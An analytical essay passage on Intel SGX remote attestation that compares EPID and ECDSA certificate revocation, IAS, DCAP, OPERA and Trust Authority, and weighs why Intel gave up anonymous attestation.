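Intel revokes a PCK certificate by adding its serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of withdrawn certificates. Intel publishes one CRL for single-processor platforms, another for multi-processor platforms, and a third for certificates signed by the root key. Each list has its own number, an issue date and a date for the next update.

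The verifier checks Intel's signature on the CRL and searches the list for the serial number from the quote. The platform does nothing extra when it signs, and its quotes do not get longer as the CRL grows. A verifier can index the list so that a lookup takes about the same time with ten entries as with 10,000.

Intel also needs less evidence to identify which certificate to revoke. If the stolen key in the film-piracy example had been an ECDSA key, the quote would have included the certificate's serial number. Any further quotes the attacker made with that key would include the same certificate, so one revocation entry would cover them all.

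Each CRL entry revokes one certificate, though, and a platform may have several. If an attacker can also derive the platform's PCKs for older patch levels, Intel has to list the certificates for those keys too to block the platform completely. Intel's certification service can also refuse to issue new certificates for a revoked processor.

A judgement about a patch level, by contrast, applies to every platform with the same patches. For each processor type, Intel publishes a signed file called TCB Info that lists patch levels and the status of each. (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and software that an enclave's security depends on.) The verifier compares the patch level in the PCK certificate with those in the file.

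When researchers find a flaw that affects a whole family of processors, Intel releases a patch, issues certificates for the new patch level if needed, adds that level to the file and marks the older ones as out of date. Intel calls this process TCB recovery. Every unpatched platform in the family then gets the result "out of date", even if Intel has no evidence that anyone has attacked that particular platform. The owner can clear this result by installing the patch and using a certificate for the new level.

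Intel's library treats "revoked" as final, and Intel instructs verifiers not to override it with a more lenient policy. If the result is "out of date", the verifier or relying party decides whether to accept the platform. The hospital might reject every unpatched server or give the rental company a few weeks to install the update. To help with that choice, the library can return a date that shows which of Intel's published security advisories the platform's patches cover.

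The same quote can get different results on the same day. Intel releases an "early" version of the patch-level file, usually on the day it discloses a flaw, and a "standard" version about six weeks later. In between, a server without the new patch can be out of date under the early file but up to date under the standard one. Neither file affects whether the server's certificate is on a CRL.

Intel withdraws trust from a whole patch level if a flaw is serious enough, and the library has a separate error code for this. The verifier then rejects every platform at that level, much as IAS could reject a whole EPID group.

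### A certificate revoked yesterday

Suppose Intel issued CRL number 41 on 1 June and gave 1 July as the date of the next update. On 9 June, investigators find forged quotes that contain the PCK certificate of the hospital's rented server. The same day, Intel adds the certificate's serial number to a new list, number 42. On 10 June, the hospital receives a quote with this certificate. Every signature in the quote is valid, and the patch level is current.

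**With fresh data,** the hospital downloads CRL 42 and finds the serial number. The verification fails, and the hospital does not send its scans.

**With cached data,** the result depends on when the cache last updated. If its copy dates from 2 June, the hospital receives CRL 41, which has a genuine Intel signature, doesn't list the serial number, and isn't due for an update for three weeks. The library accepts the quote and reports that nothing has expired. The hospital may then send its patients' scans to an attacker, even though its software followed the procedure correctly.

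Intel's caching service returns a stored CRL whenever it has one, without checking with Intel for a newer list. CRL 41 therefore stays in use until the operator or an update process replaces it.

The expiry date gives only limited protection. If the cache still held CRL 41 on 2 July, the library would report that the list had expired, but this alone would not make the verification fail. The hospital's software would have to read the warning and reject the quote. It would also need a reliable clock, since the library compares the expiry date with whatever date the software supplies.

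A better check for this case uses the CRL's number. The library can report which list it used, and the hospital can refuse any result based on a list older than number 42. This would catch the stale copy on 10 June, three weeks before it expires. The check does not need a clock, but somebody has to tell the hospital that number 42 exists.

If the rental company runs the cache, the hospital is relying on revocation data from the party it wanted protection from. The company cannot remove a serial number from CRL 42 without invalidating Intel's signature, but it could withhold that list and keep supplying CRL 41. The hospital can avoid this by downloading the lists through Intel's public service. Under EPID, IAS caught outdated signature revocation lists.

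Once it has CRL 42, the hospital can also re-check quotes it stored in May. Each quote includes the certificate, so the hospital doesn't need to contact the server to find every earlier session that relied on the key. The check doesn't show when the attacker obtained the key, so a quote from May could be genuine, but the hospital now knows which sessions to investigate.

### EPID and ECDSA compared

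The certificate in each quote makes a platform identifiable and easy to revoke. The table compares EPID and ECDSA attestation as Intel ran them for SGX.

| | EPID | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns about the platform | Its group, plus a pseudonym in linkable mode | Its PPID, processor type and patch level |
| What Intel needs to revoke one platform | Its private key or one of its signatures | The serial numbers of its PCK certificates, one of which is in each quote |
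| Work per revoked platform | At least one exponentiation per quote for the verifier; with the signature list, proofs by every honest chip in the group as well | One CRL entry per certificate; a single lookup covers the whole list, and chips do nothing |
| Who can verify a quote | Intel, through IAS | Anyone with Intel's root certificate, current CRLs and patch-level data |
| Whether old quotes can be re-checked | Yes against a newer private-key list, no against a newer signature list | Yes, against any newer CRL |

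## The case that revocation drove the change

Brickell and Li conceded in 2010 that EPID's revocation method "seems expensive", but they considered it practical because they expected revocation to be rare, for two reasons. Intel would need to revoke a key only if someone had extracted it, so a machine that was sold or stolen could keep its key. (That rule wouldn't suit AI chips diverted to a buyer whom export controls exclude.) Brickell and Li also assumed that if the hardware both stored the key and did the signing, an attacker could extract the key only by physically attacking that chip, and such attacks don't scale. When they compared EPID's efficiency with that of a rival scheme, they assumed a list of ten revoked signatures. They left more efficient revocation to future work.

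If Intel had to revoke keys more often than EPID's designers expected, EPID would be much less practical, and Intel might have wanted to replace it for that reason.

### If revocation were common

A group of a million chips is small by SGX's standards. If Intel had to revoke 2% of the chips in such a group, the upper limit in Brickell and Li's example, and did so by signature, the list would have at least 20,000 entries. At up to 10 milliseconds per entry, the figure in the designers' slides, an honest chip could need more than three minutes to sign one quote. Splitting the million chips into a hundred groups of 10,000 would cut the delay to about two seconds, but it would make each chip somewhat less anonymous.

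The private-key list avoids this drawback, but an attacker who profits from a stolen key has a strong incentive to keep it from Intel. The list is therefore most useful for revoking keys that careless thieves expose or that researchers hand over.

Neither list helps if Intel knows only which machine a thief attacked. Suppose police seize a server and find evidence that somebody extracted its EPID key, but no copy of the key and no quote that the thief signed. Intel could refuse to readmit the server the next time the group needed new keys, but the thief could keep using the old key until then. Under ECDSA, Intel could revoke the server's certificates that day.

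Someone at Intel who expected keys to be stolen regularly could reasonably have concluded that anonymous attestation would be inadequate. It is harder to say whether keys were stolen that often.

### Keys extracted since 2018

Much of the public evidence comes from van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, and from a companion website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. Many attacks on SGX leaked other secrets and left attestation alone. The public extractions of attestation keys, or of the root keys behind them, include these:

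- In August 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in several generations of Core processors that exposed EPID attestation keys. Intel issued patches and used TCB recovery to restore trust in patched platforms.
- In 2020, an attack called SGAxe leaked the keys that an attacker needs to forge attestations, according to a risk analysis on the website defuse.ca. These were again EPID keys, and Intel again answered with patches and TCB recovery.
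- In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues extracted the EPID key of a server with a Xeon E-2334, using a flaw that had been public since 9 August. Intel carried out TCB recovery for some platforms on 29 November and for popular servers and desktops in January 2023.
- The same researchers extracted the EPID key of a machine with a 6th Generation Core processor that lacked the 2018 patches. Intel had already classed such machines as out of date.
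- On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two root keys, as Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* recounts. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* identifies the chips as Gemini Lake Celerons and explains that a chip derives its PCK from these root keys. Intel published a statement, and Mithril Security judged that users did not need to take any remedial action.
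- In 2025, the researchers behind an attack called TEE.fail built a bot that signed fake quotes with a genuine attestation key, this time under ECDSA. Intel updated its CRLs in November so that the bot's quotes would fail.

Brickell and Li were partly right. Researchers have publicly extracted few keys, and ten list entries would have covered them. But Brickell and Li were wrong that each theft would require a physical attack on one chip. The flaws of 2018, 2020 and 2022 affected whole processor families, and SGX.Fail says SGX's vulnerabilities "do not require a sophisticated lab to exploit". It also reports that inexpensive, widely available PCs were vulnerable and still passed attestation. Anyone with such a PC and the necessary skill could have extracted its key, and outsiders can't tell how many people did.

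The length of Intel's EPID revocation lists would help to settle this, but no figure seems to be public. Intel described the lists in its IAS specification without giving their lengths. While IAS was running, a customer could request the signature list for any group whose ID it knew and count the entries, but the specification offered no way to download the private-key list. If the signature lists were nearly empty, as the designers expected, the delays in the example above never happened.

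### List entries or new keys for everyone

Intel's known response to the EPID extractions was TCB recovery, which marks whole groups as "out of date". Intel specifies that a platform with this result "has not been identified as compromised and thus it is not revoked". There seems to be no public record of Intel adding any of the extracted EPID keys, or signatures from them, to a revocation list, though it may have done so quietly.

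Individual revocation could not have solved the main problem, and it helps less the more easily attackers can extract keys at scale. When a flaw lets any owner extract the key from an unpatched machine, Intel doesn't know which owners have done it. To be safe, it would have to revoke every unpatched chip in the family, whether the chips used certificates or EPID keys. Intel would be listing millions of serial numbers, nearly all from uncompromised machines, when it could simply mark the old patch level as out of date.

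The argument that revocation drove the change has a serious weakness, because ECDSA has a large advantage only when thieves have taken hundreds or thousands of keys and Intel can tell which ones. Nobody has published evidence that this ever happened to SGX while it used EPID. If thefts are rare, EPID's revocation lists stay short and take little computation to check. If a flaw exposes the keys of a whole processor family, both schemes need TCB recovery.

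TCB recovery has been slow. Van Schaik and colleagues collected updates from six computer and motherboard manufacturers for six well-known SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to offer a fix for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125. These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey. Owners then had to install the update, often by hand.

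Intel also had to decide how soon to enforce each update. It announced that it would postpone enforcing one set of 2022 updates through IAS, citing feedback from partners and functional problems on some products. The announcement, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, which the moderator Sahira_Intel posted on Intel's forum, gave 18 April 2023 as the latest target date. Intel explains more generally, on a page about attestation, that a service could lose a large percentage of its users if Intel marked unpatched platforms as out of date immediately.

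Moving to ECDSA did not remove this dilemma, and Intel still recommends grace periods, but the move did bring one practical improvement. On EPID platforms, owners needed a BIOS update to change the patch level used for attestation, because the operating system applied its updates too late in the startup process to change it. Intel later let operating systems update the patch level on platforms that use DCAP. Van Schaik and colleagues suggested research into a similar mechanism for EPID platforms, so they evidently did not think anonymity was the obstacle.

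Two of their case studies show how little individual revocation would have helped. The Secret Network is a blockchain designed to keep transactions private, and each of its validating machines keeps a copy of the same master key in an enclave. A new machine could get a copy by passing attestation. The researchers registered a vulnerable machine and extracted the master key, which could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began. They tested this only on their own transactions. An attacker needed only one accepted quote and would still have had the master key if Intel had revoked the machine afterwards, under either scheme.

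The network's developers first blocked all new machines. They then used the group ID in each EPID quote to readmit processor types that did not have the flaw. Van Schaik's team worked with them and Intel to identify the vulnerable groups. The developers wanted to exclude a class of machines, and the group ID let them do so without identifying any individual machine. They also had to replace the master key, but the new key protected only later transactions.

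The other case closely resembles the film piracy that Brickell and Li described in 2010. CyberLink's PowerDVD player used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. The researchers extracted an EPID key from an unpatched machine, used it to sign their own quotes and obtained disc keys from CyberLink's service. EPID's signature revocation list was meant for thefts like this one. But PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel had already marked as out of date, because CyberLink could not reasonably expect people to update their BIOS before watching a film. If Intel had revoked the stolen key, an attacker could have extracted another from the next unpatched machine, so CyberLink's tolerance for old machines mattered more here than the burden of an entry on Intel's list.

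The TEE.fail bot is a better example for the other side. Intel had one known stolen key and could block the bot's fake quotes by updating a certificate revocation list (CRL), with no extra work for any honest chip. Intel asked verifiers to check that their copy of the list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. It also warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot included an old CRL and would keep accepting the fake quotes.

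EPID could have handled this case too, though less neatly. The bot gave out signatures, so Intel could have put one of them on the signature list. That single entry would have added a few milliseconds to each quote from every honest chip in the group.

A certificate doesn't help Intel detect a key theft that leaves no trace, either. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, posted on Intel's forum, Elod described how someone could extract a second-hand processor's key months or years before the next owner installs the processor, and use the key later. (TDX is a newer Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines.) Elod asked how an owner could restore trust in such a platform and how long it would take. Intel has no reason to put the certificate on a CRL until someone notices a forged quote.

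### A patent from 2016

DCAP's design is older than the first extraction in the list above, so its release four months after that extraction, in December 2018, doesn't show that Intel built it in response. The design appears in an Intel patent by Scarlata, McKeen and colleagues (2018), *Flexible provisioning of attestation keys in secure enclaves*, which claims priority from a provisional application of 3 June 2016. Intel filed the full application, which names ECDSA and RSA keys alongside EPID keys, on 29 September 2016, almost two years before the August 2018 disclosure.

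Scarlata and colleagues describe a machine that can use several kinds of attestation key at once. One enclave, which holds a key derived from hardware secrets, attests to other enclaves that obtain attestation keys from different providers. In one example, the manufacturer's service supplies an EPID key for one application while a third party supplies an RSA key for another. In a second example, the machine generates its own key pair, which could be ECDSA, and the first enclave signs the public key. This is very close to what DCAP later did.

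The stated purpose is flexibility, so that applications can use different attestation services and kinds of cryptography. In the description, a verifier receives revocation lists from the service that issued the keys, and nothing suggests that EPID's lists were a problem. Anati (2016) also showed third-party attestation next to Intel's own EPID service in slides for a workshop that December.

Intel had the main parts of the ECDSA design before anyone had publicly extracted an SGX attestation key, so those extractions cannot be the reason it came up with the design. An engineer who had read Brickell and Li's performance figures could have worried about revocation without waiting for an attack. The patent may mean less than it seems to, though, because applicants often name alternatives to broaden their claims.

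Revocation could still have influenced Intel's later decision to drop EPID. In the patent, Intel added ECDSA and kept EPID, and DCAP did the same in 2018. Intel didn't leave EPID out of a processor line until 2021, with the 3rd Generation Xeon Scalable chips. Researchers had publicly broken EPID keys in 2018 and 2020, and Intel had been through several rounds of TCB recovery by then.

Intel's choice of processors makes this explanation less likely. Intel kept EPID in its consumer chips and in the Xeon E-2300 series, the line from which van Schaik and colleagues later extracted a key. If Intel had been trying to avoid the burden of revoking stolen keys, these were the chips to start with. The owner of a home computer may want to extract its key, for instance to copy films, and fewer people are in a position to do so in a data centre. SGX.Fail notes that cloud customers could not have carried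 out the Secret Network attack, although the cloud company's administrators plausibly could have.

Intel may still have disliked EPID's revocation on all its chips and dropped EPID first where that was easiest. The smaller chips had existing users whose software depended on EPID, whereas the Xeon Scalable line had never had SGX, so Intel could leave EPID out without breaking anything. But the pattern fits at least as well with a preference among data-centre customers, and Intel has said that there was one.

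### What Intel has said about its reasons

Intel does not give revocation as a reason in any of its known explanations, including its introduction to DCAP, its support article on EPID and its end-of-life page.

The DCAP orientation guide comes closest to an exception. Its reasons for third-party attestation include that some environments have "requirements that conflict with the privacy properties that EPID provides". A data-centre operator would have such a requirement if it wanted to block a particular machine, but also if it only wanted to keep an inventory. Intel doesn't specify which requirements it means, and the other reasons visible in the guide concern who checks the quotes.

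Intel's silence is only moderate evidence against this explanation. A company has little to gain from announcing that attackers have stolen so many keys that its revocation system can't keep up, and "customers wanted more control" is a less embarrassing explanation. But Intel has published a good deal about SGX's flaws, including advisories and instructions for each TCB recovery. And if EPID's lists had become long enough to slow down ordinary attestation, customers would have noticed, because their own machines would have been doing the work. No such complaint seems to have become public.

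### Long revocation lists under ECDSA

Revocation takes resources under ECDSA too. Intel (2025) reported in its 29 December 2025 release notes for the Windows version of DCAP that it had enlarged its quote verification enclave "to support long Certificate Revocation List". A verifier can run its checks inside this enclave so that others can trust the result. An enclave has limited memory, and Intel evidently wanted more room for the list.

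The notes don't give the list's length or the reason it had grown. They came seven weeks after Intel's CRL update for the TEE.fail bot, but one bot would not account for a long list. The list may be long partly because a platform with several certificates takes up several entries. Intel could also be revoking certificates for reasons unrelated to stolen keys.

This evidence shows that identifiable certificates don't keep revocation lists short. But a long CRL burdens the verifier much less than a long signature list, since it requires only some memory and a larger download. If Intel really is revoking thousands of platforms individually, doing the same with EPID would have been hard, and Brickell and Li's estimate would look much worse than it does from the public extractions alone. However, the notes appeared more than four years after Intel dropped EPID from its large server chips, so they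 are weak evidence of what Intel was dealing with when it made that choice.

Intel also continues to withdraw trust from whole classes of platform under ECDSA. Intel says that after it stops servicing a product, the product's platforms can no longer get a positive attestation result once the next TCB recovery takes place. Intel doesn't need evidence that anyone has stolen a key from any of these platforms.

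### How much revocation explains

Revocation probably explains very little of Intel's decision to build ECDSA attestation. The design came before the public extractions, and Intel presented it as a way to let other companies run attestation services. Revocation may have played a small part in the later decision to leave EPID out of the Xeon Scalable line. By then ECDSA was working, and Intel could use it to revoke a platform without slowing down the others if it knew the platform's serial number. If a published count showed that some groups had thousands of entries on the old signature lists by 2020, revocation would look like a major cause.

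The burden of giving patched machines new keys is a more plausible complaint than the burden of the lists, because Intel had to do this repeatedly. Under EPID, each patched platform had to contact Intel and join a new group. Software can do this automatically on a machine with an internet connection, and Intel describes doing so for its management engine, a separate processor that also used EPID. It is harder in a data centre that keeps its servers off the internet. With ECDSA, the operator can supply the new certificates from a local cache. This would have been an advantage for Xeon Scalable customers, but it comes from reducing their servers' dependence on Intel, and only indirectly from giving up anonymity.

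## The case that verification through Intel drove the change

Only Intel's web service, IAS, could verify an EPID quote, so a data centre that wanted to verify quotes itself needed a different kind of quote. On this explanation, customers objected to depending on IAS, and Intel built a replacement that they could run themselves. The replacement used ordinary certificates, and the loss of anonymity was a side effect.

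### One check through IAS

Suppose the hospital had rented its server in 2020, while IAS was running. According to Intel's specification for the service, a check went roughly like this:

1. The hospital signs up on an Intel web portal. It receives an ID, which has to appear in every quote made for it, and a secret subscription key, which it has to include in every request. Anyone can use the test version of IAS, but the production version requires a form and Intel's approval.
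2. The hospital downloads the signature revocation list for the server's EPID group and passes it to the server, along with its ID and its challenge.
3. The server's quoting enclave signs the quote and encrypts the signature so that only IAS can read it.
4. The hospital sends the quote to IAS. It can add a random string of up to 32 characters, which IAS repeats in its reply so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
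5. IAS decrypts the signature, verifies it and checks it against Intel's revocation lists.
6. IAS returns a report with the result, the time and a copy of everything in the quote except the signature. Intel signs the report, and the hospital checks Intel's signature with a certificate that it downloaded after registering.
7. The hospital compares the enclave's measurement with the one it expects, because IAS judges only the platform. If they match, the hospital sends the scans.

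*MAGE* (2020), a design for groups of enclaves that attest to one another, attributes Intel's role to the encryption in step 3, which means that whoever receives the quote has to forward it to IAS. The hospital can read the rest of the quote, including the measurement, but can't tell whether a genuine processor produced the quote or the rental company made it up.

When IAS was overloaded or down for maintenance, it returned an error, and the customer had to try again later. The rented server could still produce quotes, and an enclave that already had its secrets could keep working. But the hospital could not safely start a new session, because it had no way to check the new enclave's key. An outage would do more damage in a data centre where thousands of short-lived programs attest to one another all day, because no new program could receive its keys, even if every machine there was working.

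Intel's closure of IAS in 2025 was in effect a permanent outage for older chips. No other company could take over the service because the quoting enclaves on those chips encrypted their signatures for Intel.

Each request also gave Intel information about the customer. Chen and colleagues list the customer's ID and possibly its internet address, the enclave's measurement, the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code, and 64 bytes of data that the enclave attached to its quote. Intel would not have seen any scans, and the hospital's 64 bytes would have held only a hash. But Intel could have worked out which program the hospital was running and how often it started a session. Although EPID hid the rental company's server from Intel, the hospital had to identify itself in every request.

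Chen and colleagues accepted that anyone who uses SGX has to trust Intel's processors. They thought trusting an internet service was different, because outside attackers or dishonest employees could compromise it.

### What customers asked for

When Intel introduced DCAP in December 2018, it explained that it had created IAS because, while designing SGX, it noticed that nobody offered a service for general-purpose attestation with TPMs. Intel said that as more customers adopted SGX, it consistently heard that large enterprises and service providers wanted to build their own attestation capabilities. It gave them the components and a guide to assembling them, and added that it was "not intending to build a service at this time."

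Intel's *Orientation Guide*, published in 2019, gives four reasons for what it calls third-party attestation:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where programs cannot reach internet services at run time.
- Some are reluctant to outsource decisions about trust.
- Some applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, work better without a single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy.

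Only the last of these is about anonymity, and it raises the separate matter of whether customers wanted it at all.

Lack of internet access is a serious obstacle to verification through Intel. Many cloud companies and data centres keep their servers off the internet and, according to Intel's guide, don't rely on outside services for run-time operations. With DCAP, a proxy server with controlled internet access can collect the certificates and revocation lists when the operator installs its machines, and verifiers can then use the local copies. However, Intel's first version of the caching software still needed the internet at run time to fetch certificates, and Intel expected operators to adapt it.

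The postponed enforcement date that Sahira_Intel announced is an example of outsourcing trust. Customers had to accept Intel's delay or judge patch levels for themselves, and one schedule could not suit a bank and a film-streaming service equally well.

Intel's signed reports weaken the peer-to-peer case, because a machine could get one report from IAS and show it to every other machine. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) builds attestation into the standard protocol for secure connections, and Chen and colleagues explain that the scheme uses IAS reports to authenticate the certificates. With reused reports, a network of 1,000 machines would need about 1,000 checks, plus repeats to keep the reports fresh, instead of the 999,000 needed if each machine checked the other 999 through IAS. The network would still be unable to admit new machines when IAS was down.

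People outside Intel had similar complaints, which matters because a company has an obvious reason to describe its decisions as responses to its customers. Chen and colleagues considered IAS too slow for cloud programs that start and stop frequently, and unable to handle the volume of requests from private blockchains with thousands of machines. A user named Yi asked on Intel's developer forum whether a company could run its own EPID attestation server and manage its own revocation list. Scott replied that only IAS could generate the signature revocation list and recommended DCAP. *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives* (Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer, 2020) also describes DCAP as answering concerns about availability and improving performance.

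The idea may not have come from customer feedback. Intel first filed for its patent on a similar design only about eight months after SGX reached buyers. Early customers could have complained by then, but Intel's engineers could also have foreseen the problem.

This explanation fits Intel's choice of processors better than the revocation explanation does. Data centres isolate their servers and may verify quotes constantly, whereas a home computer playing Blu-ray discs usually has an internet connection and needs attestation only occasionally. The explanation also fits Intel's 2022 statement about data-centre customers and control.

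### Anonymous quotes without IAS

The trouble with this explanation is that customers could have verified attestations locally without losing anonymity. A verifier needs only the group public key and current revocation lists to check an EPID signature, and Intel could have supplied both. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* says Intel set up IAS "instead of publishing the group public keys".

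Intel gave service providers more choice with EPID on other devices. Intel explains on its EPID developer website that a service provider can use Intel's verification service or build its own verifier with Intel's software kit. The issuer supplies verifiers with the group public keys and the revocation lists. To allow the same for SGX, Intel would have had to publish the keys and lists and stop encrypting the signatures.

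Chen and colleagues showed with OPERA that local verification of anonymous SGX quotes was practical, even without those changes. OPERA creates a new EPID group on top of Intel's:

1. An operator starts an issuing enclave on a public server. The enclave generates the secret that admits members to the new group, and the operator never sees it.
2. Each SGX platform runs an attestation enclave. Through an ordinary IAS check, this enclave proves to the issuing enclave that it contains the right code and runs on a genuine, up-to-date processor. It then joins the new group and receives an EPID key.
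3. When the hospital asks for a quote, the attestation enclave on the rented server signs one with its new key.
4. The hospital verifies the quote on its own computer, using a certificate for the group's public key. The certificate includes an IAS report, which shows that the key came from a genuine issuing enclave.

The issuing enclave has to renew its certificate regularly, for example daily, to show that its processor is still in good standing. A dishonest operator could evade this check by sending IAS an old quote and receiving a report with a new date. Chen and colleagues prevented this by having the enclave put a hash of a secret random number and the operator's stated time into each quote. The certificate is useless without the number, and the enclave reveals the number only if the time on Intel's report is close to the stated time, for instance within five seconds.

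Under this arrangement, Intel sees OPERA's own enclaves contact IAS but doesn't learn which program the hospital runs or when it starts a session. The hospital can't tell which server signed a quote. Each quote also has to show when the attestation enclave last contacted IAS. An exact time could identify the server, so the enclave rounds it, for example to the day.

Chen and colleagues tested OPERA on a Dell laptop with a Core i7 processor and a Wi-Fi connection. They used empty revocation lists and averaged the times over 10,000 runs.

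| Step | OPERA | Through IAS |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a quote | 5.17 ms | 8.46 ms |
| Verify it | 13.81 ms | 195.25 ms |
| Total | 18.98 ms | 203.71 ms |

Verification through IAS took 195 milliseconds, about fourteen times as long as OPERA's 13.81. The basic EPID check accounted for 13.77 of OPERA's 13.81 milliseconds, so the group signature did not make IAS slow. Most of the IAS time was probably spent on the network and on Intel's handling of the request, and a customer with a better connection would have waited less.

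The test used empty revocation lists, which makes both systems look better. It therefore supports local verification only when the lists are short, which is also the only case in which EPID works well.

OPERA reduced but did not end the dependence on Intel. Each platform still needed an EPID key from Intel before it could join, and both kinds of OPERA enclave had to check in with IAS periodically. A server that produced 1,000 quotes a day would need one check a day instead of 1,000, and an IAS outage would do no harm until the last certificate expired. But Intel could have blocked an operator by refusing it access to IAS. Chen and colleagues hoped there would be too many operators to ban, and argued that Intel would gain customers by supporting the project.

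They also sketched a version that used DCAP in place of IAS. A platform would show its PCK certificate to the issuing enclave, which would admit the platform to the EPID group without recording or sharing the certificate. Customers would see the issuing server's certificate but not that of the machine running their program. Because the issuer is an enclave with published code, customers would not have to trust its operator to admit only genuine platforms.

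Intel knew about this work. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had discussed with Intel launching OPERA as a free, open service. Two years later, Intel released its 3rd Generation Xeon Scalable chips without EPID.

Intel doesn't seem to have explained why it switched to ECDSA instead of opening EPID verification to others, but there are plausible practical reasons. Ordinary software can already check ECDSA certificates. With EPID, an isolated data centre would have to pass revocation lists to its servers and relay their requests to join new groups. A proxy server could do both, but a company would accept another system to run only if somebody wanted the anonymity.

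The wish for local verification is therefore a good explanation for why Intel built a second system, but it explains the loss of anonymity only if customers cared little about anonymity.

### The upkeep of local verification

When a forum user asked whether IAS could check ECDSA quotes, Intel replied that the service provider had to build its own attestation service. That service does not need to contact Intel for every quote. If the hospital started 1,000 sessions a day, it would send IAS about 30,000 quotes a month under EPID. With ECDSA, it could verify all of them itself, using data downloaded from Intel's certification service and refreshed a few times during the month. An outage at Intel would interrupt its work only if the stored data expired before the service was restored.

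In return, the hospital and everyone else who verifies quotes must keep that data current. Kimura raised one such problem in *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a post on Intel's forum. The certificate for the key Intel uses to sign its patch-level files was valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025. No replacement had appeared, and Kimura's company, Datachain, strictly enforced every expiry date in its attestation system. Intel then issued a new certificate, and Datachain's service continued as normal.

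Kimura also cited an Intel guide saying that downloaded patch-level data should remain valid for 30 days, and asked which date a verifier should use if the signing certificate expired sooner. The thread ends without an answer. Under EPID, Intel's staff would have handled such details inside IAS.

Intel's overlapping versions of the patch-level file caused a more serious problem. According to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post on the security company Fortanix's website, the versions used to be at most six weeks apart. But for the TCB recovery of 12 March 2024, Intel kept an outdated version valid for up to six months after disclosing the flaw, and for the recovery of 12 November 2024 it allowed twelve months.

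A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell a valid old file from a valid new one. The rental company could therefore have left its servers unpatched for a year and supplied the hospital with the old file, and the hospital's checks would still have succeeded. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began to publish a signed list of version numbers, which verifiers can use to reject files that are too old. Beekman urged everyone who ran a verifier to add the check. (Fortanix sells confidential-computing products and had already added the check to its own.)

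Verifiers also have to keep up with changes to Intel's interfaces. In *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would close two old versions of the certification service's interface on 13 May 2026, postponed from 30 April. Anyone still using them had to move to version 4. But verifiers already had this burden with IAS. Intel scheduled version 1 of its interface to close on 10 January 2018, ten months after announcing version 2.

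ECDSA removed the delay and the dependence on a live connection, and moved much of the maintenance from Intel to its customers. A large cloud company has staff who can manage expiry dates and version numbers, and may prefer to do so. A hospital is more likely to get them wrong, and some mistakes, such as accepting an old patch-level file, produce no error message. Customers still depend on Intel to judge which patch levels are out of date.

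### Intel's return to central verification

Intel later built the kind of service it had ruled out for the time being in 2018. It began a limited release of the service, then called Project Amber, in August 2023 and made it generally available as Intel Trust Authority that September (Intel, 2025). Customers at first bought subscriptions through Intel's sales staff. In June 2025, two months after IAS closed, Intel made subscriptions free for customers who use trusted hardware on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud. Intel now offers optional paid support.

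Intel promotes Trust Authority as a way to avoid "the cost and complexity of building your own attestation service", though it had earlier praised DCAP for letting customers build one. The two can suit different customers, and Intel recommended both as replacements for IAS.

Trust Authority also addresses a weakness of local verification in rented data centres. Chen and colleagues warned that a data centre operator that also verifies the quotes could run a program on a machine without SGX and still report a valid attestation. The hospital would have to verify the quotes itself or find a verifier independent of the rental company, and Intel is an obvious candidate. Trust Authority gives customers more say than IAS did. Since November 2023, they have been able to write policies that accept or reject a platform according to its patch date or the security advisories that affect it. From September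 2024, the service could also attest Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

Some customers evidently did not object to having Intel check their quotes. Some of the earlier objections were probably about having no alternative, or about needing internet access at run time. Trust Authority's users on public clouds generally have that access.

Who verifies a quote and whether the quote identifies the platform are separate choices, and there is a system for each combination:

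| | Platform anonymous | Platform identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Intel verifies each quote | IAS | Trust Authority |
| Customers can verify quotes themselves | OPERA | DCAP |

With Trust Authority, Intel brought back a central verification service, but not anonymity. By 2023 it had little choice, because its newer data-centre chips could produce only ECDSA quotes. A hospital that uses Trust Authority for SGX now gives Intel the same kinds of information about itself that IAS collected, plus a certificate that identifies the server.

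## The case that customers did not want anonymity

Data centres could have used OPERA to keep their servers anonymous, but the extra system was justified only if their customers valued anonymity enough. On this explanation, few did, because recognising a laptop can expose its owner, while a server belongs to a company that already keeps an inventory. If SGX's users had moved from laptops to servers, anonymity would have lost most of its purpose before Intel removed it.

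### From personal computers to servers

The best-documented consumer use of SGX is film playback. PCs used it to decode copy-protected ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, according to a 2022 Intel support article. Some PC owners also volunteered as "miners" for blockchain projects such as Phala, running enclaves on their own machines.

Intel left SGX out of its Core processors from the 11th generation onwards. In November 2021, Lister asked in a Phala forum post, *Intel SGX & 11th gen CPUs*, what the plan was for the miners. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* pointed out that Intel's data sheet for the 12th generation listed SGX as deprecated, so the newest PCs could no longer play the discs. Intel vice president Anil Rao explained in *Rising to the Challenge* that the company had moved its PC plans towards security technologies built for PC uses, but that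 its Xeon server chips were "full steam ahead" with SGX. Intel was referring customers to Rao's post by 25 January 2022.

SGX reached Intel's large servers in 2021, around the time it was disappearing from new PCs. The new servers could also run much bigger enclaves. Intel lists at most 512 megabytes of enclave memory for the Xeon E line and 512 gigabytes for its latest large processors.

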